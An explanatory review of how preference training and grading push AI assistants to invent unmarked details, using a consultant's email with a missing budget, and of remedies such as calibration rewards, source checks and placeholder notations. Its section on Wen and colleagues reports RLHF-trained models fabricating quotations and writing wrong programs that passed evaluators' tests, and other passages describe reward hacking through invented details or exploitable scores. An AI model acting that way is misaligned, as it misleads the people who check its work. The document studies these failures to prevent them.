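Raters might penalise a bracket more than a hedge if they see the bracket as a refusal to do part of the job. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues compared ten kinds of error and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresented source material had much less influence. Refusals were also easier to identify. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers agreed at 0.94 on whether a text contained a refusal but only at 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. A bracket is similarly easy to spot, but a rater would have to check the notes to catch an invented price. More recently, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven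 feedback datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, tend to vote against refusals. However, an email missing only one figure is very different from a refusal, and neither study tested anything like it.

Raters may not have a settled opinion about bracketed placeholders. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. They accept that comparisons between clearly better and worse answers are more reliable. But if the choice between $40,000 and [agreed budget] depends on what the rater has in mind, the wording of the question could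 matter a lot. Raters asked "Which email is better?" may focus on how finished each one looks, but they might think about where the price came from if asked "Which would you rather check and send?"

### Does vague wording escape the penalty?

An assistant that loses points for hedges and bracketed placeholders might score better with vague wording, which shows no sign of doubt. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models and people respond to vagueness, as well as to length, list-like structure, jargon and flattery. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

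Reward models' preferences about structure largely matched people's. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. Raters showed the same preference in 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data, choosing the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. A preference for structure need not count against placeholders, because an email can keep its layout and headings and still contain [agreed budget].

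The reward models disagreed with the human majority much more often on jargon and vagueness, on more than half of the pairs for each, and they favored both features more than people did. Raters in the training data only slightly favored jargon, choosing the more technical answer 54.4% of the time when the two differed. The reward models apparently amplified this weak preference into a strong one. Across all five features, the correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices averaged +0.36, against −0.12 for people's choices.

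Three language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did. Newer models have replaced all three and may judge differently. Still, developers who use models in place of human raters risk rewarding vague answers more than people would, because both kinds of automatic scorer showed this bias.

The result suggests that "the budget for the website is as we agreed at the meeting" might score well with a reward model, but the test used a broader kind of vagueness. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, loose claims that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" replace a specific account of how it reduces fat and inflammation. The email is vague about only one detail, which people may mind less. Readers in Do and Geyer's experiment did not think biographies were worse when the system made only the doubtful claims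 vague. Vague wording could therefore appeal to people and score well with reward models, even though it hides the gap from the reviewer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that it might do well in training data partly because vague statements are hard to prove false.

### Rewards for detail and for precise doubt

Some automatic judges favour detail for its own sake. *BiasScope* (2026), a method for finding such biases, reported that the language model Qwen3-8B tended to favour more elaborate answers even when the extra detail made them no more accurate or relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence from Wang and colleagues that reward models can favour "hallucinated supporting details", meaning details a model made up. This is the finding closest to a preference for unmarked guesses, but a reward model that prefers an invented detail to no detail might still prefer a visible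 placeholder to either.

Reward models can also favour expressions of doubt, provided they are precise. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested a proposed reason by adding the trait to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason was correct, the first score should rise and the second should fall. From 50 pairs of answers scored by the open reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six traits that could earn undeserved reward, including polished wording, assertive wording and precise ranges of uncertainty.

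Their example shows how that last preference can go wrong. A user says that a model's expected accuracy is around 70%, with about 2 points of variation between runs, and asks what to expect. The plain reply is "around 70%", and the altered one adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to that figure. Nothing in the user's message supports 80–90%, so the added caution is an invented detail that makes the answer look better calibrated than it is. An assistant could similarly learn to write [$40,000, 85% sure] when it doesn't know the budget. Fifty pairs from a single reward model can't show how common this is.

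Some instructions for raters explicitly reward precise doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scoring instructions from UltraFeedback, an influential dataset in which a language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well it follows the request. On the honesty scale, an answer gets 5 if it is correct and confident, or if it states exactly where it may be wrong. An answer with small mistakes and a general expression of doubt gets 4, "I don't know" gets 3, a confident answer with major errors gets 2, and a confident, entirely wrong one gets 1. This scale rates precise doubt much more favorably than the reward models in Fein and colleagues' test rated a general hedge.

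The honesty instructions don't mention placeholders, so a judge would have to decide how to score a marked gap. It could treat [agreed budget] as precise doubt and give it 5, or as "I don't know" and give it 3. Suppose the silent guess of $40,000 scores 2 if the judge notices that the figure isn't in the notes, and 5 if it doesn't. The guess then averages 5 − 3q, where q is the chance that the judge notices. A gap that scores 5 always does at least as well as the guess, but one that scores 3 does better only if q is above two-thirds.

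The other three scales can favor different drafts. The truthfulness instructions count new facts that don't fit the user's request or material as hallucinations, which should lead a careful judge to compare the price with the notes. Under the helpfulness instructions, the judge considers whether an answer seeks clarification where needed. But the scale for following the request gives full marks only when an answer meets every requirement, and the email was supposed to confirm the budget but doesn't yet. The instructions don't show how consistently a judge applies them, but they show that developers can ask for different preferences from those Fein and colleagues measured.

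### Why a bracket may score differently from a hedge

A search found no study that had raters or reward models score the same draft with a bracketed gap and with an invented detail, and no published scoring instructions that cover the two cases. Raters and reward models could plausibly penalize brackets either more or less than they penalize hedges.

A rater who dislikes a hedge can ignore it and still have the answer, but a bracketed placeholder leaves information out. Next to a complete email, a draft with a placeholder may look as if the assistant stopped early, and raters penalize refusals severely. Square brackets also make the draft resemble an unfilled template, while a hedge is ordinary prose. Someone who asked for an email ready to send could reasonably object to the brackets.

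On the other hand, a bracketed placeholder takes up very little of a draft. The hedge in Fein and colleagues' test was longer than many of the answers it introduced, whereas [agreed budget] is two words in an email of perhaps 150. The placeholder casts no doubt on the start date or the description of the website. It is also more useful than "I'm not entirely sure" because it shows the user what to supply.

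The largest difference is that a rater can look up the answer to a trivia question but not the unrecorded budget, so Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking, which depends on knowing the correct answer, doesn't apply here. The rater can still see that the notes give no amount, so the relevant standard is whether the notes support the figure. By that standard, a draft that marks the gap should rank above one that fills it with an unmarked guess, even if the guess is right.

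Researchers could easily test directly whether raters and reward models prefer drafts that look finished. They could remove one detail from a set of notes and write four drafts that differ only in how they handle the missing detail: a silent guess, a marked guess, a marked gap or vague wording. Reward models could score all four, and human raters could compare them with and without the notes. If raters preferred the silent guess only when they couldn't see the notes, the problem would be how developers present drafts to them. If they still preferred it with the notes in view, they would be favoring a finished look even though they could check that the notes don't contain the detail.

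## How does training turn a taste for finish into invented details?

Even without a direct test of how raters score marked gaps, an example with assumed numbers can show how raters' mild preference becomes a model's habit.

### From comparisons to a reward

Imagine many pairs of emails like the consultant's. One email in each pair contains [agreed budget], and the other contains a silent guess at the price. Suppose raters notice 30% of the guesses, and choose the email with the gap 90% of the time when they do. When they notice nothing wrong, they see a finished email next to an unfinished one, and choose the one with the gap only 25% of the time. The email with the gap then wins

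0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 44.5%

of the comparisons. These raters strongly dislike invented prices, but they miss most of them, so the guess wins more often than it loses.

The reward model turns this win rate into scores through the standard formula given earlier, the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that a rater prefers A a logistic function of the difference in reward, 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate how uncertain reward models are, describes the usual training rule, in which the developer adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. For these emails, the average is smallest when the predicted win rate equals the real one. The guess wins 55.5% of the time, so its score ends up higher by ln(0.555/0.445), or about 0.22.

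The result would reverse if raters noticed more than about 38% of the guesses, which is the value of q that solves 0.9q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.5. If raters minded gaps less, and chose the gap 40% of the time when they noticed nothing wrong, that threshold would fall to 20%.

### From a reward to a habit

A lead of 0.22 is small, but training can magnify it. How much depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the assistant's starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the formula for the behaviour that this kind of training aims at:

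new probability of a draft ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a silent guess, relative to a gap, by e^(0.22/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about nine, so an assistant that left a gap in half of such emails before training leaves a gap in a tenth of them afterward. The table shows how the result changes with the raters' attention when the other assumptions stay the same.

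| Guesses that raters notice | Comparisons the gap wins | Reward for the gap minus reward for the guess | Drafts with a gap after training (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.0% | −0.49 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 44.5% | −0.22 | 9.9% |
| 40% | 51.0% | +0.04 | 59.9% |
| 50% | 57.5% | +0.30 | 95.4% |

The raters' behaviour changes gradually from row to row, while the assistant's changes almost completely. A weaker penalty makes the switch sharper. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment with a β of 0.02, and at that value a lead of 0.22 multiplies the odds by about 63,000.

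The formula simplifies real training. Developers stop before the assistant reaches the theoretical optimum, and the reward model has to learn about gaps from comparisons between drafts that also differ in many other ways. The scale of the rewards matters too, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The last column therefore illustrates the mechanism and does not forecast what any assistant will do.

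Training also affects which guesses survive. A price of $400 for a company website looks odd, so raters might notice it 60% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the gap would beat it in 64% of comparisons. If raters noticed a price of $40,000 only 10% of the time, the gap would win 31.5% of comparisons. A reward model that can distinguish the two prices will penalise $400 and reward $40,000, so the assistant learns to make the guesses that raters are least likely to catch.

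### Right-or-wrong grading

Grading, as well as human taste, pushes models towards guessing. Developers train and test models on questions with known answers, and often give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading keeps models inventing facts. A guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, while saying "I don't know", leaving out a doubtful detail or asking for clarification earns none, so even a very poor guess is worth making.

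In a review of ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, nine used strict right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, had a language model grade answers against a list of criteria, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained an invented detail.

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the rule in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess then earns

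p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3). A guess with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and is worth making. The consultant's $40,000, with its 30% chance, loses 1.8.

This is Chow's rule for classifiers, applied to an exam. No single penalty suits a whole email. In the earlier comparison, a silent guess at the budget was worthwhile only if it was at least 96.7% likely to be right, which corresponds to a penalty of 29.5 points, while the closing line needed no penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm in each application, but consider it impractical to tailor penalties this way in a general benchmark. If each question states its own threshold, one model can learn to follow them all.

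Their paper also explains where the guesses come from. Before any preference training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the analysis predicts that the model will invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

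Kalai and colleagues proved which answer scores best under this grading, but they did not train models with and without the penalty. Their argument is built around single questions with an answer key, and it sets aside errors that depend on context outside the conversation, such as an error about the unrecorded budget. Giving the assistant a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

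### When neither the model nor the rater can check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was programming, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Thirty-five people judged the story answers and ten students judged the programs.

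Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved more of their output. They also approved far more of the output that was wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
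| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Models invented evidence both before and after training. The early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but the later ones were more convincing. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. In programming, it wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators ran.

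A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary preference training. They found that the code had cut the stories off early. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the part the model received. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions.

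Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three set-ups, with general user preferences, using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned to do little better than chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids.

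The check makes the 2024 figures weak evidence about training in general, where the model and the rater usually have the relevant material. However, the faulty set-up resembles the consultant's email quite closely. The assistant cannot see the agreed budget, and a rater without the notes cannot tell that the price has no source. In those conditions, a reward model can score only how convincing the text is. But Wen and colleagues required an answer to every question, so their experiment can't show whether training would have made gaps rarer.

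### Correcting the reward model

If reward models penalise doubt too heavily, a developer can try to repair them before using them to train an assistant. Fein and colleagues, who measured the penalty on hedges, did this by editing the internal numbers from which a reward model computes its score. They ran the same answers through the model with and without "I'm not entirely sure" and averaged the numbers for each version. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents hedging. For each new answer with internal numbers h, they replaced h with

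h − α(p · h)p

before the model computed its score. With α at 1, this removes everything that lies along the hedging direction.

The correction worked as intended on all five reward models. They still scored the plain version higher when they could rank the answers correctly, but now scored the hedged version higher when they ranked the answers wrongly. Their average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

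The right strength for the correction is hard to set in advance. Fein and colleagues also applied the method to the reward models' preferences among confidence labels. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the favoured label and the model's own correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α at 1, then fell to 0.01 with α at 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, setting α to 1 cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. An excessive correction removes useful information about confidence along with the bias. Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected models, so the effect on its writing is unknown. To protect marked gaps, a developer could build a separate direction from pairs of drafts with and without brackets, but reward models may not represent brackets as simply as they do hedges.

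Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, retrained the reward model instead. They took pairs of answers that raters had already compared and added random confidence scores. The reward model then learned to prefer high confidence on the answer that raters had chosen and low confidence on the one they had rejected. Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

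r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.2 gets a reward of 1.36 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.04 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.8 gets 0.64 at 90% confidence and 0.96 at 10%, so the model gets a higher reward by stating low confidence in its weaker answers.

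Both methods improved calibration on multiple-choice questions of common sense. Ordinary preference training left Llama3-8B with an average gap of 17 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. Retraining the reward model reduced the gap to 12 points, and adjusting the reward reduced it to 5. Accuracy stayed about the same, and scores on tests of general conversation changed little. But on school mathematics, when the model had to answer without showing its working, it was right only about one time in ten, and the gap stayed above 80 points with either method.

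A more basic problem with silent guesses is that both methods treat whatever raters chose, or the reward model scored highly, as the better answer. This saves the work of collecting new judgements about correctness. In the illustration, however, raters chose the invented price in 55.5% of comparisons, so a reward model retrained on those choices would learn, on balance, to favour high confidence in an invented price.

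Correcting one fault in training can also create another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a small open model with a penalty for longer answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the decline. Training without the length penalty left all these measures roughly unchanged.

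A penalty on silent guesses might similarly push an assistant towards vague wording, which reward models already favour, or towards leaving the budget out. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a developer can't rule out such shifts by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The developer has to train an assistant with it, or use it to pick among an assistant's drafts, and then examine the output. For missing details, that means counting every way a draft can handle them, including those that leave no visible sign in the text.

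### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward for questions with known answers. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to measure calibration. A model with a probability p of being right does best on average to state q = p, which earns p². Since p² grows with p, the model also has a reason to give its most likely answer.

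Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about the budget. If it writes $40,000, it earns 0.09 on average by stating 30% confidence, but 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 by claiming to be certain. This reward therefore favours admitting uncertainty about a guess over presenting it as fact, whereas right-or-wrong grading would give both 0.3 on average.

The training data suit the problem of missing details unusually well. Each question needed facts from two paragraphs, which Damani and colleagues mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs in a third of cases and both in another third. After training on 20,000 of these questions, the model answered 62.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model trained with right-or-wrong grading. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the other model.

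The benefit was smaller on other kinds of question. There, the model trained with the new reward had a gap of 21 points, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the model trained on right-or-wrong grading. Right-or-wrong training had made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse, which supports the concern of Kalai and colleagues. The new reward improved calibration on these questions, though it was still not good.

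A model trained on this reward does not learn to leave gaps, because a gap scores zero and p² is never negative, so a gap can't score higher than a guess. To encourage gaps, a developer would have to give them some credit. If a gap scored 0.25 points, for instance, a well-calibrated model would leave one whenever its best guess had less than a 50% chance of being right. The developer also needs a right answer to score against. For an unrecorded budget, the developer can get one by starting from complete notes and deleting the figure, but there is no right answer for a choice the user has yet to make.

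The experiments on these remedies used open models with at most about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Today's leading assistants are far more capable, and they may start with different habits and respond differently to the same rewards.

### Raters who check the notes

The most direct remedy is to help raters notice invented details. A developer can show them the notes alongside each draft, with written criteria that tell them to look for the source of every name, date and figure. If raters then noticed 80% of guesses instead of 30%, the placeholder would win 77% of the comparisons in the illustration, and its reward would be 1.21 higher than the guess's instead of 0.22 lower. A language model could do the same check by searching the notes for each figure in the draft.

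Wen and colleagues found some support for basing rewards on checking. When they trained models on correctness instead of the raters' likely approval, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators far less often. That result comes from the same code that Chandna and colleagues criticised, so the size of the effect may not be reliable.

Raters can miss errors even when they have the source. The evaluators in the story task had the full passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but only three minutes to use it. Checking one price against a page of meeting notes is much easier. But the rater would have to look up the sales tax rate elsewhere, and couldn't use the notes to catch a figure that the note-taker wrote down wrongly.

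A rubric that is too strict also causes errors. A rater who marks down everything without a source will mark down a good closing line like "I look forward to working with you" because it isn't in the notes. The rubric has to require support for facts about the world but not for ordinary wording.

### How a careless remedy teaches needless gaps

An assistant trained on bad incentives in the other direction would fill emails with brackets, writing [start date] even when the notes give 3 March. Several reward schemes that look reasonable produce this behavior.

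One mistake is to give a gap as many points as a correct detail. The assistant then has nothing to gain from reading the notes, because a gap always earns full marks while a date might be wrong. Another is to set the penalty for errors too high. With a threshold of 99%, a wrong detail loses 99 points, so the assistant scores better on average by leaving a gap for a closing line that has a 95% chance of being suitable, or a tax rate that has a 90% chance of being right. In the earlier comparison, a silent guess was better for the consultant in both cases.

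Even a score that rewards honest probabilities can encourage wrong answers when it is used in training. The logarithmic score, which forecasters often use in place of the Brier score, rewards honesty in the same way. But its penalty has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a model could exploit that by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. If Damani and colleagues had used it in their reward, a model with a 30% chance of being right would have scored −0.31 on average for its honest best answer. It could have scored zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. By the same calculation, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the best honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a draft, the equivalent would be a detail with such strong disclaimers that it is no more useful than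 a blank.

The choice of training examples can do the same damage as the scoring. If a developer collects only requests in which a detail is missing, an assistant that always writes a bracket gets a perfect score without learning to tell when one is needed. The developer should also include the same requests with complete notes, much as Damani and colleagues kept both relevant paragraphs in a third of their questions. Some examples should put the missing figure in a file the assistant can open, so that finding it scores higher than leaving a gap.

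A workable scheme for facts ranks a supported detail first, a marked gap second and an unsupported detail last. Suppose these earn 1, 0 and −3 points. If the notes contain the start date and the assistant copies it correctly 98% of the time, writing the date earns 0.98 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.92 on average, compared with 0 for a gap. If the notes contain no budget, any figure the assistant writes loses 3 points, so the gap scores higher. After training, the developer should report both how often the assistant invents a detail that the material lacks and how often it leaves a gap for one that the material contains, because an assistant can bring the first rate to zero by never guessing or the second by always guessing.

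## How can a system mark gaps and doubtful passages?

Training can make an assistant more willing to leave a gap, but the system still has to identify which details need one. The method depends on why a detail is in doubt. The client meeting notes don't include a budget, which anyone can confirm by reading them. They don't include the sales tax rate either, but the model may have learned it from its training text, so software has to estimate how likely the model is to be right.

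### Checking a draft against its source

Software can look for missing details in two ways. It can take a list of what the text must contain and search the notes for each item, which reveals the missing budget even if the draft never mentions one. It can also search the notes for the source of every name, date and figure in the finished draft. This catches the invented $40,000 and any invented detail that nobody asked for, but it doesn't catch details the draft leaves out.

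Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, tested the list method on legal documents for people without lawyers. They set requirements for a letter to a landlord, a contract of sale and an employment contract, then wrote five flawed texts for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each text with the requirements and wrote questions to ask the user. For 14 of the 15 texts, its questions covered everything missing. Real documents would be harder, because the test texts were short and the researchers had planted the flaws. However, today's models are much stronger.

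GPT-4o also asked for details that the list did not require. The landlord letter had to state whether the tenant had contacted the landlord, but the model also asked how, and whether the landlord had replied, despite instructions to keep to the list. The answers might well improve the letter, but if the assistant writes brackets instead of questions, every extra question becomes another gap to fill.

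A published example from the same test shows how this kind of check can miss a guess. A seller writes that Reed Thomas will pick up a car on 20 December 2024, and the requirements call for the date of the sale. Without requesting that date, the model produced a contract in which the sale also takes place on 20 December, which is plausible but not what the seller wrote. Lauritsen and Westermann counted only entirely new facts as inventions, and by that definition they found none in the 15 documents. Searching the seller's text for "20 December" would also have missed the guess, because the date appears there as the pickup date.

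An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, is better suited to such cases than a search for matching words. Notes that read "budget agreed" support "We agreed a budget" but not "We agreed a budget of $40,000". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, gave language models questions with reference text, split the answers into separate claims and compared ways of scoring each claim. Small entailment models matched or outperformed language models that rated their own confidence in the claims, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

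### Estimating doubt from repeated answers

The notes don't establish the tax rate. A common way to estimate whether the model knows it is to ask several times and see whether the answers agree. A single uncertainty score for a whole answer doesn't show which detail is doubtful, and scores for individual words are hard to interpret because most words make no claim on their own. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores spans, which are stretches of text that each contain one checkable piece of information. In its example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. "Polish physicist" gets an uncertainty score of 0.08, while "1901", which is wrong because she won the physics prize in 1903, gets 0.81.

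To obtain scores for training, the researchers had a model answer each of about 20,000 prompts once, and then 20 more times with some randomness. A second language model split the first answer into claims and judged whether each of the other 20 supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The uncertainty of a claim is

contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

They then trained a small add-on to predict this score from the first model's internal numbers, so that in use the model needs to generate only one answer. Only developers with access to those numbers can use the add-on, which rules out most outside users of commercial assistants.

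Five people checked 2,000 of the spans, and 18.6% of the details were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues set aside the fifth that the add-on rated most doubtful, 10.5% of the rest were still wrong. In a text with 100 such details, marking the 20 most doubtful would flag about ten errors and ten correct details, and leave about eight errors unmarked. The confidence that the model stated for each whole answer was much less useful, since setting aside the least confident fifth left 16.4% of the rest wrong.

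This method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model has firmly learned last year's tax rate, all 20 answers will give that rate and the measured uncertainty will be zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The formula also doesn't count versions that omit the detail. Suppose the assistant writes $40,000 in its first email, and of the next 20 versions, 17 leave the price out and three repeat $40,000. The uncertainty is 0/(0 + 3), or zero, the lowest possible score, even though the 17 omissions are good evidence that the figure has no source. Software should therefore check the notes first for any detail they ought to contain, and reserve the comparison of repeated answers for general knowledge such as the tax rate.

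### Setting the threshold

Uncertainty scores rank the details but do not set a threshold for marking them. Conformal factuality, a method from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), sets the threshold using examples that people have already checked. A developer collects some outputs, splits each into claims, gives every claim a confidence score and labels it true or false. For each output, the developer then finds the lowest confidence threshold that would remove all the false claims.

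Suppose the developer has 50 checked outputs and wants at least 80% of future outputs to contain no false claims. The developer sorts the 50 thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the 41st, because 51 × 0.8 is 40.8, which rounds up to 41. If a new request resembles the old ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions before, between or after those 50. The chosen threshold therefore has a 41/51 chance, or 80.4%, of being high enough.

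Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4 and scored each claim by how many of five further answers also contained it. Removing the lowest-scoring claims, about half of the total, raised the share of short biographies without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%.

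The mathematics also allows a system to weaken a claim instead of removing it, since a less specific statement is less likely to be false. For example, the system could say that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky instead of naming Sinking Spring Farm. Mohri and Hashimoto's system only removed claims. Do and Geyer produced vaguer wording for the biographies in their experiment by having a language model split each sentence into facts, make the doubtful ones less specific and merge everything again. They then reviewed and corrected the results by hand, so their experiment doesn't show that a fully automatic version would be reliable.

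Removing doubtful claims from a draft leaves no sign that anything is missing. GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gave a date and place of birth. The filtered version has neither, and it reads so smoothly that a reader wouldn't suspect a cut. A developer could instead use the same threshold to decide where to put bracketed placeholders. The guarantee covers only the claims that remain as plain statements, so replacing the others with marked gaps doesn't affect it.

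The guarantee holds on average over many requests, not for each one. Chen and colleagues found that it broke down when new questions differed from the checked examples, so a firm that set its threshold on follow-up emails could not rely on the guarantee for contracts. At strict settings, the filter often removed so much that nothing useful remained, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims.

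*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that the target is less meaningful if the labels come from an automatic checker that makes systematic mistakes. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a guarantee that adapts to each request, but this takes more data. The researchers generated 300 texts in each of eight categories, and a small consultancy is likely to have far fewer checked emails than that.

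### Six notations for the budget

Once software has found the missing budget, it has to show the consultant. The table compares six ways to do so.

| Notation | What the consultant sees | What it tells the consultant | Cost to reading | Can software find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mark | The budget for the website is [..]. | Something is missing here | Very small | Yes, by searching for the exact characters |
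| Bracket naming the detail | The budget for the website is [agreed budget]. | What to supply | Small | Yes, by searching for brackets |
| Bracket with a proposed value | The budget for the website is [$40,000? Not in the notes, please check]. | A possible answer and why it needs checking | The largest within the sentence | Yes, until somebody deletes the brackets |
| Coloured span | The budget for the website is $40,000, with the figure in orange. | The figure is doubtful, but not why | Small for one span, larger for many | Only while the text keeps its formatting |
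| Confidence label | The budget for the website is $40,000 (confidence: low). | How doubtful the figure is, but not why | Moderate, and it grows with every label | Yes, if the labels always have the same form |
| List of open items | Below the email: "Agreed budget: not in the notes." | What is missing and why, but not where it goes | None in the email, but the consultant has to look back and forth | Yes, but it needs a link to the right place in the email |

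The notations differ most when somebody copies the email into another program. Brackets are ordinary characters, so they survive. Colour disappears if the consultant pastes the email as plain text, leaving "the budget for the website is $40,000" with no sign that the figure is a guess. A drafting tool that uses colour should therefore convert each coloured span to a bracket when the text leaves the tool.

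A proposed value has a similar weakness, because the consultant can delete the two brackets and the question mark in a second without checking the figure. With an empty bracket, the consultant at least has to type something.

A bare [..] also looks very similar to the mark editors use for words cut from a quotation. A reader might mistake it for a deliberate cut, and a search would return both gaps and cuts.

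The list can explain more than a bracket without cluttering the email. But if the budget sentence contains a guess of $40,000, a consultant who sends the email without reading to the bottom of the page sends an unmarked guess. The list works best with a bracket in the text. The email can contain [agreed budget], and the list can explain that the notes mention an agreement but no amount, and that the shared folder has no quotation.

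### How much to colour

A system can colour well-supported passages as well as doubtful ones. After a pilot study with ten people, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) settled on three designs in *Highlight All the Phrases*. The first coloured every part of an answer on a scale from red for unsupported to green for supported. The second coloured only the parts that scored below the midpoint, and the third printed a numerical score beside each part. The researchers applied each design to whole phrases and to single terms, and showed all six versions to two groups of 104 IBM employees.

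Both groups preferred the version that coloured every phrase. These preferences don't show whether colour helps anyone catch errors, which the next section covers. In the second group, numerical scores on single terms ranked no better than an unmarked answer, and one participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read. The amount of marking also mattered. Colouring single terms seemed to help the first group, whose answer had only ten marked terms. The second group saw answers with 17 or 39 marked terms and rated them harder to check than plain text.

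Do and colleagues warn that a red-to-green scale is a poor choice for colour-blind readers. Do and Geyer chose orange for doubtful text and blue for reliable text, after one of their six interviewees remarked that orange generally means something is wrong. Most interviewees preferred highlighting to italics or strike-through. One also gave a good reason to mark every removal in a long paragraph: the remaining sentences may no longer connect.

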